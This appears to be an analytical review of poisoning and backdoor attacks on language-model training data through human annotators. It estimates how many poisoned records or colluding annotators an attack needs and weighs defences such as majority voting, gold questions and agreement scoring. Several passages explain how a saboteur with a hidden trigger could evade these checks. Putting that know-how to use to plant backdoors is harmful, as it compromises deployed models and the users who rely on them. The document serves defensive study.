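Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the two correct answers score 1 while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely.

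Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because this calculation doesn't use anyone's opinion about which answer is better. Their reasoning covers only GRPO when a rule scores the answers. If a company scored them with a reward model trained on human comparisons, the annotators' judgments would affect the scores.

Sanderson and colleagues cite one exception, the attack in *Hail to the Thief* on decentralized training, in which computers belonging to many different parties generate the answers and share them. A dishonest participant can contribute answers that satisfy the rule but also contain material the attacker chose, and the rule rewards the whole answer. The attacker must control a machine in the training network. When an AI company generates the answers on its own computers, annotators and vendors have no such control.

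Poisoning the tasks themselves is a more realistic attack. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attacker added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of between 8,000 and 13,000 and left the scoring rule unchanged. The model could earn its reward on the poisoned tasks only by also answering a harmful request. After training on the mathematics set, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 76% of test requests that carried the trigger, compared with 11% for a model trained on clean tasks. Without the trigger, it was about as safe as the clean model. The attacker used several other models to select the most effective tasks, which takes more skill and computing power than reversing a label but doesn't require access to the company's own model.

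## How many annotators an attack would take

The number of people an attacker would have to recruit, bribe or impersonate depends on the poisoning rate, the size of the dataset and how much of it each annotator writes. The table gives the smallest amount of poison that clearly worked in each study, though some studies tried only one or two amounts.

| Training method | Study | Poisoned records | Share of dataset | Result |
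|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Wan and colleagues | 100 | 2% | Misjudged 93% of negative texts naming James Bond |
| SFT | Sanderson and colleagues | 90 | 2% of refusal examples | Complied with over 90% of triggered requests |
| SFT | Al Mamun and colleagues | about 20 | 0.2% | Refused 73% of questions on one party's health policy |
| Reward model, then PPO | Rando and Tramèr | 212, then about 2,100 | 0.5%, then 5% | Corrupted the reward model, then the finished model |
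| PPO | Dutta and colleagues | about 425 | 1% | Answered 62% of triggered violent prompts harmfully |
| PPO, no trigger | Wang and colleagues | about 9,900 | 3% | Wrote reliably longer answers |
| Best-of-N, no trigger | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 2,000 | 4.6% | Praised a chosen name in nearly every answer |
| DPO | Pathmanathan and colleagues | about 212 selected, or 1,700 random | 0.5%, or 4% | Gave clearly more harmful answers with the trigger |
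| Rule-based scoring | *Backdoors in RLVR* | 200 | about 2% of tasks | Answered 76% of triggered requests harmfully |

These results measure different kinds of success, so comparing them doesn't rank the training methods. The SFT results describe models straight after SFT, before any later training that might remove the effect.

### From percentages to people

Suppose 200 annotators had contributed equally to the 42,500 comparisons in Anthropic's harmlessness data. Each would have supplied about 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the dataset, so one dishonest annotator could have poisoned the same share that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Three could have reached the 1.5% at which Sanderson and colleagues' DPO attack succeeded 92.8% of the time, and ten could have reached the 5% at which poisoning survived PPO. The ten would have to agree on a trigger, because if each used a different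 one, each trigger would appear in only 0.5% of the data.

One person's 212 comparisons might do less damage than the 212 in the experiment. If annotators have equal workloads, the attacker has to poison every comparison they submit. Rando and Tramèr drew theirs at random from everyone's conversations, so the poison covered many kinds of harm. When they poisoned only conversations about murder, poisoning 0.5% of the data left the reward model's accuracy with the trigger at 54.4%, compared with 42.5% for random selection. The trigger had weakened the model's judgment without reversing most of it. At 1%, the murder-only attack lowered accuracy to 36.3%. An annotator who mostly works on one subject might therefore need a partner to poison enough data.

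Real annotators don't contribute equally. Roughly 20 workers made about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues collected, counting helpfulness and harmlessness together. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe Anthropic's red-teaming in more detail. There, 324 workers held 38,961 conversations, and about 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the total. Dividing the 42,500 comparisons in the same proportions gives these figures:

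| Who the attackers are | Comparisons per person | People for 0.5% | People for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 200 equal contributors | 212 | 1 | 10 |
| Average members of the busiest 20 (Bai and colleagues) | 1,700 | 1 | 2 |
| Average members of the busiest 50 (Ganguli and colleagues) | 680 | 1 | 4 |
| Average members of the other 274 (Ganguli and colleagues) | 31 | 7 | 69 |

The busiest worker in a group must have produced at least the group's average. So if the harmlessness data was as concentrated as the whole collection, one person made at least 4% of it. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed about that much random poison for DPO. To reach 0.5%, that person would have to poison at most one in eight of their records.

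This concentration helps only an attacker who can choose whom to bribe or impersonate. A worker recruited at random from the red-teaming project would have supplied 0.3% of the conversations on average, however the work was divided, and most workers supplied far less.

But a newcomer could also become one of the busiest workers by working enough hours. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, each with five conversations. At about four comparisons per conversation, that is about 40 comparisons an hour. At this pace, an attacker would need a little over five hours to produce 212 comparisons and about 53 hours to produce 2,125. Anthropic paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 per task, so it would have paid the attacker roughly $800 to $1,000 for the 2,125 comparisons needed to reach 5%.

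The estimate assumes that nobody limited or rejected the attacker's work. Ganguli and colleagues found that some honest workers produced conversations in bulk by reusing one template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, because MTurk pays per task, which rewards speed. Producing conversations in bulk would take far longer on projects like the Mercor writer's, where a single task took hours.

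### Does the share matter, or the number?

All of this arithmetic assumes a dataset of 42,500 comparisons. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a company can protect itself by collecting more data. Five percent of a million comparisons is 50,000, or about 1,250 hours of work at the same pace. If an attack needs a fixed number of comparisons, 53 hours would be enough however large the dataset is.

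Rando and Tramèr's experiments don't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of different poisoned records, because every run used a dataset of the same size and the two always rose together. The dataset poisoned at 3% held about 1,275 different poisoned comparisons, and the one poisoned at 5% held 2,125. Rando and Tramèr concluded from their two-pass PPO experiment that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts a model sees in training, but the result could also mean that repeating poisoned records helps an attack less than adding new ones. Separating the two effects would require keeping the poisoned records fixed while adding clean data.

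Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran that kind of experiment, though not with PPO. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and Rando took part in both studies. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount.

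The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken output, and the models poisoned with 250 documents showed rises above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

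In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. Packing many of them into the same batch (the group of examples behind one update) made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

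These results apply only indirectly to annotators, who don't write the web text a model trains on. Gibberish is also simple to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a far larger frontier model steal data.

### The same test on fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are more relevant, and the researchers mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route for the attack. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, and trained it for one pass on new SFT datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 records. The datasets mixed ordinary instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that ended in a trigger and were paired with harmful answers.

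The hundredfold increase made very little difference, and the attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned records. One model trained with 100 poisoned records out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and none that lacked it. When a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, the model refused 93% of the time.

Souly and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Dataset size again mattered little, although this model needed more poisoned records than Llama did. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. They give firmer numbers for a simpler backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. Its success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records in total. Ninety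 records are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

For Llama, the researchers fitted an equation to the results:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of records and $k$ is the number of poisoned ones. As $k$ grows, $0.86^k$ shrinks toward zero, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. According to this equation, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned records to reach the same success rate in a dataset of 100,000 records as in one of 1,000. A similar equation for the German backdoor gives about five more. The equations are less reliable for exact counts. The German one predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned records, but the actual runs took 50 to 90, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

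The training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 records, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned records to pass 80% at the highest learning rate and 90 at a rate sixteen times lower. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and an annotator would neither know nor control it.

The order of the data also mattered. When all the harmful requests came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless records afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Corrective training needed far fewer examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 German questions with English answers cut the German backdoor's success rate below 30%. So 50 to 90 records may be enough to plant a backdoor, but later training could weaken or remove it before the model reaches users.

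In a company's safety data, honest refusals would vastly outnumber poisoned records. The Llama experiment also left out this imbalance, because it always used equal numbers of the two and enlarged the dataset only by adding harmless instructions. Sanderson and colleagues partly filled this gap with an experiment in which 90 poisoned examples succeeded against 4,410 honest refusals.

One contractor could probably poison the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data alone. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT's SFT dataset of 13,000 prompts, an average of 325 each. An attack that took 90 poisoned records would need little more than a quarter of one contractor's share.

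A more complicated behavior can take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to teach a small agent, based on Qwen3-4B, to make hidden calls to software tools. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data had no consistent relation to success, which supports Souly and colleagues, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, or the agent began to misbehave without the trigger.

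That would be as many examples as two or three InstructGPT contractors wrote, and demonstrations for agents probably take longer to write. If each demonstration took two hours, 750 would take one person 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

Preference data has had less of this kind of testing. In the closest test, Hillel and colleagues trained a model with KTO and found that an attack still worked with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones.

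### What the theory says about larger datasets

Nika and colleagues studied how many comparisons an attacker must add to turn a simplified model into a chosen target. For DPO, ignoring rounding, the number $m$ is at least

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\big(D-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2-\bar n$$

$D$ is the distance between the target's parameters and the starting model's, $\epsilon'$ is the error the attacker will accept, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and $\bar n$ is the number of honest comparisons. With no honest data, the minimum grows with the square of $D$. But the formula subtracts $\bar n$, so with 42,500 honest comparisons it sets no minimum unless the first term is larger than 42,500.

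Nika and colleagues also prove that a certain number of added comparisons is always enough, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the honest dataset. An attack may need far fewer, so Yang and colleagues are wrong to cite the result as showing that an attacker's data must grow with the honest data. The two bounds together leave open whether a larger dataset protects a company against added comparisons.

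The answer is clearer in Yang and colleagues' own work on reversed labels, where the minimum number of reversals in a simplified version of DPO is proportional to $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$, the strength with which the clean data pulls the model away from the attacker's goal. Because the DPO loss in their analysis is a sum over comparisons, doubling the dataset with more honest labels of the same kind roughly doubles both the pull and the minimum number of reversals. When honest labels directly oppose the attacker, the attacker therefore has to reverse roughly the same share of the labels however large the dataset is.

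A backdoor is different if no honest prompt contains the trigger. In a simplified model that keeps separate parameters for the trigger, honest comparisons don't change those parameters, so adding more of them doesn't make the attack harder. This would explain why a fixed number of records was enough for Souly and colleagues. It also suggests that an attacker would need more annotators as the dataset grows to skew a model's behavior on a well-covered subject, but might not need more to plant a trigger. Real language models don't separate their parameters this cleanly. Clean preference training erased Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor even though the trigger never appeared in it, so honest data can sometimes counteract a trigger indirectly.

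The number of reversals also depends on how well they work together. Yang and colleagues prove that no set of $K$ reversals can succeed if

$$\big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon\big)^2 \;>\; B^2\,\big[K+\mu K(K-1)\big]$$

$B$ is the largest push that any single reversal can give, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will tolerate in the gradient. $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two most similar pushes line up. Suppose the attacker has to overcome a pull of $10B$, with no error allowed. The formula gives a minimum of 10 reversals if the pushes all point the same way, and 100 if they are all at right angles to one another. With $\mu$ at 0.2, close to the value in one of Yang and colleagues' synthetic tests, the minimum is 21. The records of an annotator who works on a single subject are probably more alike than those in the dataset as a whole, which could make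 their reversals more effective on that subject.

Yang and colleagues also tested their methods on Reddit preference data, reversing 7 of 50 comparisons in one case and 10 of 401 in another. Those numbers shouldn't be used to estimate how many annotators an attack needs, because the researchers first chose which labels to reverse and then defined the attacker's goal as the result. They therefore knew in advance that 7 or 10 reversals would be enough.

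### Conditions these studies did not test

None of these studies poisoned a frontier model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because the larger dataset offers more places to insert poison while the number of poisoned records needed stays almost the same, and this may be true of frontier models too.

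The experiments also used simpler mixtures of data than a company would. A developer might combine work from several vendors with users' ratings and answers written by AI, repeat a small, trusted dataset several times, and use only a sample of a large one. An annotator's 200 records could be repeated several times in training, or most of them could be left out. None of the experiments on preference labels tracked individual annotators. They spread poisoned records across a finished dataset, whereas a real attacker's records would share one person's style and favorite subjects.

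Current training recipes add further stages, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. None of these studies held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed and added clean ones before running PPO, so the PPO estimate can't be extended to a larger dataset. Ten annotators could reach 5% of 42,500 comparisons. With a million comparisons, ten might still be enough, or the attack might take 235 people each doing the same amount of work.

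## Redundant labeling and checks on annotators

The head counts so far assume that each comparison gets one label and that nobody checks it. But a company can have several people label the same comparison and keep the majority's choice, and it can test each annotator against known answers or other people's work. Companies adopted these methods mainly to deal with careless workers, who make mistakes on all kinds of comparisons. A saboteur may label honestly all week and lie only when a certain phrase appears, or may coordinate false labels with other annotators. The main weakness of the usual checks is that they are poorly suited to catching either tactic.

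### Majority voting

Suppose that a share $p$ of a company's annotators collude, that the company assigns three annotators at random to each comparison, and that the honest ones never make a mistake. The colluders decide the label when they hold two of the three places, or all three:

$$\Pr(\text{colluders win})=3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

The formula includes a factor of 3 because any of the three annotators could be the honest one. If $p$ is 5%, the formula gives 0.7%, whereas the same people would control 5% of the results with a single label per comparison. In a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, voting by a panel of three would cut the number of false labels from about 2,125 to about 310, and a panel of five would cut it to about 50.

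The formula assumes a large workforce. In a team of 40 with two colluders, only 0.4% of comparisons would go to both, because nobody votes twice on the same comparison. A lone attacker can never hold a majority of three, so they win only when an honest annotator makes a mistake.

Redundant labeling depends heavily on random assignment. On a marketplace where workers choose their own tasks, colluders can choose the same ones. If each comparison gets three labels and 5% of the annotators collude, they supply 15 of the 300 labels for every 100 comparisons. Two labels win a vote, so they could decide as much as 7.5% of the dataset, compared with 5% if the company bought one label per comparison. The votes must also come from different people, since a person who works under several accounts can vote several times.

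Honest annotators make mistakes, and each mistake on a comparison that an attacker wants to corrupt adds a vote for the attacker's label. If one of the three annotators is malicious and each honest annotator errs independently with probability $e$, the attacker's label wins when at least one honest annotator errs, which has probability $1-(1-e)^2$.

| Honest error rate | Bad label wins with one attacker among three | Bad label wins with three honest annotators |
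|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 12% | 23% | 4% |
| 25% | 44% | 16% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

When honest annotators make many mistakes, voting can also increase the effect of collusion. Suppose again that 5% of annotators collude and the company assigns people at random. If honest annotators err 25% of the time and each comparison gets one label, the colluders raise the share of wrong labels on the comparisons they target from 25% to 28.8%. With three labels and a vote, they raise it from 15.6% to 20.0%. Voting leaves fewer wrong labels overall, but the colluders' contribution grows slightly, from 3.8 percentage points to 4.4, because honest annotators often split and a colluder's vote then decides the result. When honest annotators err only 5% of the time, voting cuts that contribution from 4.8 points to 1.9. For a small group of colluders, voting increases the contribution once the honest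 error rate exceeds about 21%.

### How often honest annotators are wrong

Whether 5% or 25% is the better figure depends on what the annotators are judging. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both easy and hard cases. They built a safety test set in 13 language settings, asked five AI models whether each item broke a stated rule, and kept only the items on which at least four agreed. Ten people then judged each item in a sample. Individuals matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time on simple requests, 82.8% on requests disguised as professional or official business, and 72.6% on answers close to the line between safe and unsafe. Some of the mismatches may be the AI models' mistakes rather than the annotators'.

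The majority vote of ten people matched the dataset's label on 82.7% of the borderline answers. If each person had erred independently 27.4% of the time, the majority would have matched on about 89%. Some answers apparently misled many people or were mislabeled in the dataset, and adding votes does little to correct either problem.

People with detailed definitions can do much better. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI answers after agreeing on definitions and examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

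$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_{\text{chance}}}{1-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

$A$ is how often two people agree, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The researchers used a version that counts large disagreements more heavily, and each pair scored between 0.91 and 0.95. A common mistake was overlooking a brief warning in a long answer.

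In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students judge prompts that a set of AI classifiers had found hard to call. The students' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were equally common, this means two students would have agreed on about 78% of prompts. Two students who each erred independently on 13% of prompts would agree at the same rate. The students agreed most on the clear-cut cases.

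Choosing between two answers can be harder than judging one. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers on only 63% of comparisons. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), contractors and researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 85% of the easiest. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

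An honest error rate of 5% is therefore reasonable when people with clear definitions judge blatant harm, while 12% may be more realistic for ordinary crowd workers. For borderline cases, 25% is reasonable and may be too low.

Redundant labeling should help against backdoors, because the most useful comparisons to reverse are probably the blatant ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues got their strongest results by reversing comparisons where a clean model most strongly favored the right answer. Honest annotators are most likely to outvote an attacker on those comparisons. Skew is harder to stop. To train a model to write longer answers, Wang and colleagues chose to reverse comparisons that a clean reward model had scored as nearly equal. If each honest annotator is equally likely to pick either answer in such a comparison, one attacker in a panel of three wins 75% of the time.

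Honest mistakes may also favor the attacker. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied 100 people who had rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so a vote's outcome can depend heavily on who is on the panel. However, these people rated single prompts, and a lenient annotator may still see which of two answers is worse.

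### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known correct answer, mixed into an annotator's ordinary work. An annotator who gets too many wrong may lose a bonus or the job. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question has an almost indisputable answer and looks like any other task.

Undisputed answers are hard to find in preference data. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI bought labels from Scale AI. The researchers themselves chose the same text out of four only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%), which complicated the vendor's quality control. To address this problem, Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to select the comparisons where its predictions were most confident.

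They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person picked the safer answer in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were gold questions. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

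| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, passed | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary tasks | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The realistic questions separated careful from careless people better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7. But with 45 people in each half, the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance. The seven other tasks also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment shows little about borderline work.

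Two gold questions are far too few for a real project. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred, and warn that annotators can game a system with fewer. They also show mathematically that if annotators always worked in the same way, the uncertainty about whether a good one passes would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. But people who know about the test can relax until they only just pass. The variance of the result then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

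A saboteur who uses a trigger can pass gold questions by answering honestly whenever the trigger is absent, because the company can't write a gold question around a phrase it doesn't know. Gold questions would also have been hard to disguise in Anthropic's project, where each comparison came from the worker's own conversation and a ready-made question would have looked out of place. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, make a similar point about ratings from ordinary users, whose questions a company can't choose. Gold questions are more likely to catch someone who mislabels a whole subject, if the company thinks to include that subject.

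### Agreement scores

A company can also check an annotator's labels against those of an expert or other annotators. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, the researchers completed about 100 tasks themselves and gave the same tasks to every contractor who compared answers. The contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

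At that level of agreement, a dishonest annotator is hard to distinguish from an unlucky one. Suppose an honest annotator agrees with the expert on 75% of comparisons, and an attacker reverses a tenth of their own labels. The attacker's agreement is then $0.9\times 0.75+0.1\times 0.25=70\%$. The number of labels the expert has to check to tell the two apart is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}}{a_0-a_1}\right)^2$$

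where $a_0$ is the honest agreement rate and $a_1$ the attacker's. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of honest annotators, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 catches 80% of attackers. The answer is about 480 labels for each annotator. It changes greatly with the quality of the honest labels and the attacker's restraint:

| Honest agreement | Share of labels the attacker reverses | Attacker's agreement | Labels to check |
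|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 86% | about 50 |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | about 480 |
| 75% | 2% | 74% | about 11,700 |
| 63% | 12.5% | 59.8% | about 1,380 |

The last row applies Anthropic's agreement rate to an average member of its 20 busiest workers, who could have poisoned 0.5% of the dataset by reversing an eighth of their labels. An expert would have had to check about four fifths of that worker's roughly 1,700 comparisons to have an 80% chance of catching them.

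A false-alarm rate of 5% is also too high, because it would flag ten out of 200 honest annotators. Lowering the rate to 0.1% raises the number of labels needed from 480 to about 1,190.

Liu, Wang and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about annotators who guess on part of their work. On three of four preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 checked labels to distinguish such an annotator from a fully attentive one, even under optimistic assumptions. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, experts would have to check a few hundred of them every week, and a company with enough experts for that could have them do the labeling instead.

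Their alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and check whether their answers match. This needs no expert, and someone who guesses will contradict themselves about half the time. But a saboteur who follows a fixed rule gives the same answer both times, so the method would rate them as an excellent annotator. The researchers do not assume that annotators mean harm.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

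Experts are expensive, so statisticians have looked for ways to judge annotators from their labels alone. The standard method dates from 1979 and bears the names of its inventors, Dawid and Skene. It gives each annotator $i$ a table of probabilities $\Gamma^i_{h,l}$, the chance that this person answers $l$ when the correct answer is $h$. The calculation starts from a first guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote. From that guess it estimates each person's table, then uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. At each round, the probability that $h$ is the correct answer $Y$ to a question is

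$$\Pr(Y=h\mid \text{labels})\;\propto\;\pi_h\prod_i \Gamma^i_{h,\,l_i}$$

where $\pi_h$ is how common that answer is overall and $l_i$ is the label that annotator $i$ gave.

When the two possible answers are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both, the method amounts to a weighted vote. An annotator with accuracy $a$ has a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is 2.9 at 95% accuracy, 1.1 at 75% and zero at 50%. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the method counts that annotator's answers as votes for the opposite label, and a saboteur who reversed every label would help the company find the correct ones.

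A saboteur could exploit the weights by working carefully until the method rates them 95% accurate, then lying about a comparison that contains their trigger. If two honest colleagues, each rated 75% accurate, vote against them, the saboteur's weight of 2.9 exceeds the colleagues' combined 2.2. The method then gives the false label a 68% chance of being correct, whereas a plain majority vote would have rejected it.

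Honest workers can cause a milder version of this problem. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares Dawid–Skene with majority voting and finds that Dawid–Skene does better when a few experts work among many people who guess. Majority voting does better when each worker is an expert on only one type of item, because Dawid–Skene then gives people too much weight on items they know nothing about. A saboteur with a trigger is similarly uneven, being reliable on everything except one type of prompt.

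The method also assumes that honest annotators make their mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, warns that colluders can do particular damage to methods that depend on independence, which would treat the same false label from three colluders as three separate judgments. Some newer methods look for colluders as outliers, but only work under certain conditions. The one in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) requires more honest annotators than the square of the number of possible answers, so at least five for a choice between two. A group that lies on only one comparison in fifty would also give very little evidence of being unusual.

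Peer prediction is another way to score annotators without knowing the correct answers. An annotator's score is the rate at which they agree with a colleague on the same question, minus the rate at which their answers match on different questions. Two people who always pick the first answer match every time on both, so they score zero. If two attentive people agree on 75% of shared questions and their answers to different questions match half the time, they score 0.25.

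*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to catch workers who paste their tasks into a chatbot. Such workers agree with each other because they consult similar models. The researchers therefore had a language model answer the questions too, and made the subtraction only between questions to which it had given the same answer. Workers then earn little credit for agreement that the model's answers alone could explain.

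They tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons, each labeled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. Real datasets don't record who cheated, so they replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. The new method averaged 0.85, Dawid–Skene 0.68 and counting agreements 0.65. In the worst tenth of the runs, Dawid–Skene scored 0.41 or lower, so it rated cheaters above real annotators more often than not. When no cheater used a chatbot, Dawid–Skene often did better than the new method.

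None of these simulated cheaters was designed to change a model's behavior. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues consider practical covers annotators who answer some questions honestly and give uninformative answers to the rest. They acknowledge that catching arbitrary strategies may require checking many answers against known ones. An annotator who lies about 1 comparison in 50 would get almost the same scores as an honest one.

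### Separating writers from rankers

Anthropic's workers judged the answers to their own prompts. A company may get more protection against backdoors by having different annotators write the prompts and judge the answers. Suppose it sends each prompt to a randomly chosen annotator who did not write it, and 5% of the annotators collude. The colluders can still put the trigger in every prompt they write, but honest annotators will judge the answers to 95% of those prompts. If honest annotators err 25% of the time, about 29% of the labels on triggered prompts will be wrong, compared with 25% elsewhere. The reward model can learn almost nothing about the trigger from such a small difference. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, by contrast, every comparison with the trigger had a reversed label.

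This protection needs only one label per comparison. A company that also uses voting should keep the writer off the panel. If a colluding writer holds one of three votes, the group needs only one of the other two to win. It gets that vote on about 10% of the triggered prompts, even when honest annotators make no mistakes. Excluding the writer reduces the group's wins to 0.7% of those prompts.

Having different people write the prompts and label the answers is awkward for long conversations, because the writer has to choose an answer at each turn before the conversation can continue. The company could use that choice only to continue the conversation and have someone else supply the label used in training, but the second person would have to read everything that came before. Separating the two jobs also does little to stop an attacker from skewing the labels, since someone who always prefers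 longer answers can do so on anyone's prompts.

Someone else has to read refusal examples to check them, because one person writes both the request and the reply, so there are no labels from several annotators to compare. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI reports that it occasionally judged contractors' written answers partly by how likely other contractors were to criticize them. Such readers are more likely to catch a reply planted to comply with a harmful request than one planted to refuse a legitimate request.

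### What repeated labels cost and who collects them

Collecting three labels instead of one for each of 42,500 comparisons would require 85,000 extra labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of labeling errors, 1,200 labels from MTurk cost $572, or about 48 cents each. At that rate, the extra labels would cost roughly $40,000. This excludes the time the researchers spent on about five rounds of reviewing work and sending back rejected items.

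The cost depends mostly on how long each judgment takes. The students who worked for Ferrao and colleagues took a median of 57 seconds per prompt. At the $12 an hour that Zhao and colleagues paid, that is 19 cents a label and about $16,000 in total. The comparisons for *WebGPT* took around ten minutes each, which would raise the total to $170,000 at the same wage. For a million comparisons, the total would range from about $400,000 to $4 million, before any vendor's fee.

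A large AI company could afford this, but the same money would also buy new comparisons, and the published accounts show companies choosing those. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many as possible. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each because of the cost, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Anthropic banned a few workers for very poor work. Otherwise, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its researchers hoped that a large and varied dataset would give about as much value for the money as a smaller one with more checking.

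Repeating only a random sample of the labels costs less. In its 2022 project on self-critiquing models, OpenAI generally gave 5% of tasks to ten contractors each. If a company took a second label on a random 5% of comparisons, about 11 of an attacker's 212 false labels would fall into the sample. Their number alone would not stand out among ordinary disagreements, but a reviewer who read the disputed prompts together might notice an odd phrase repeated among them. The false labels outside the sample would still reach the training data. The company might limit the harm with a training method built to tolerate some reversed labels, like the one in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

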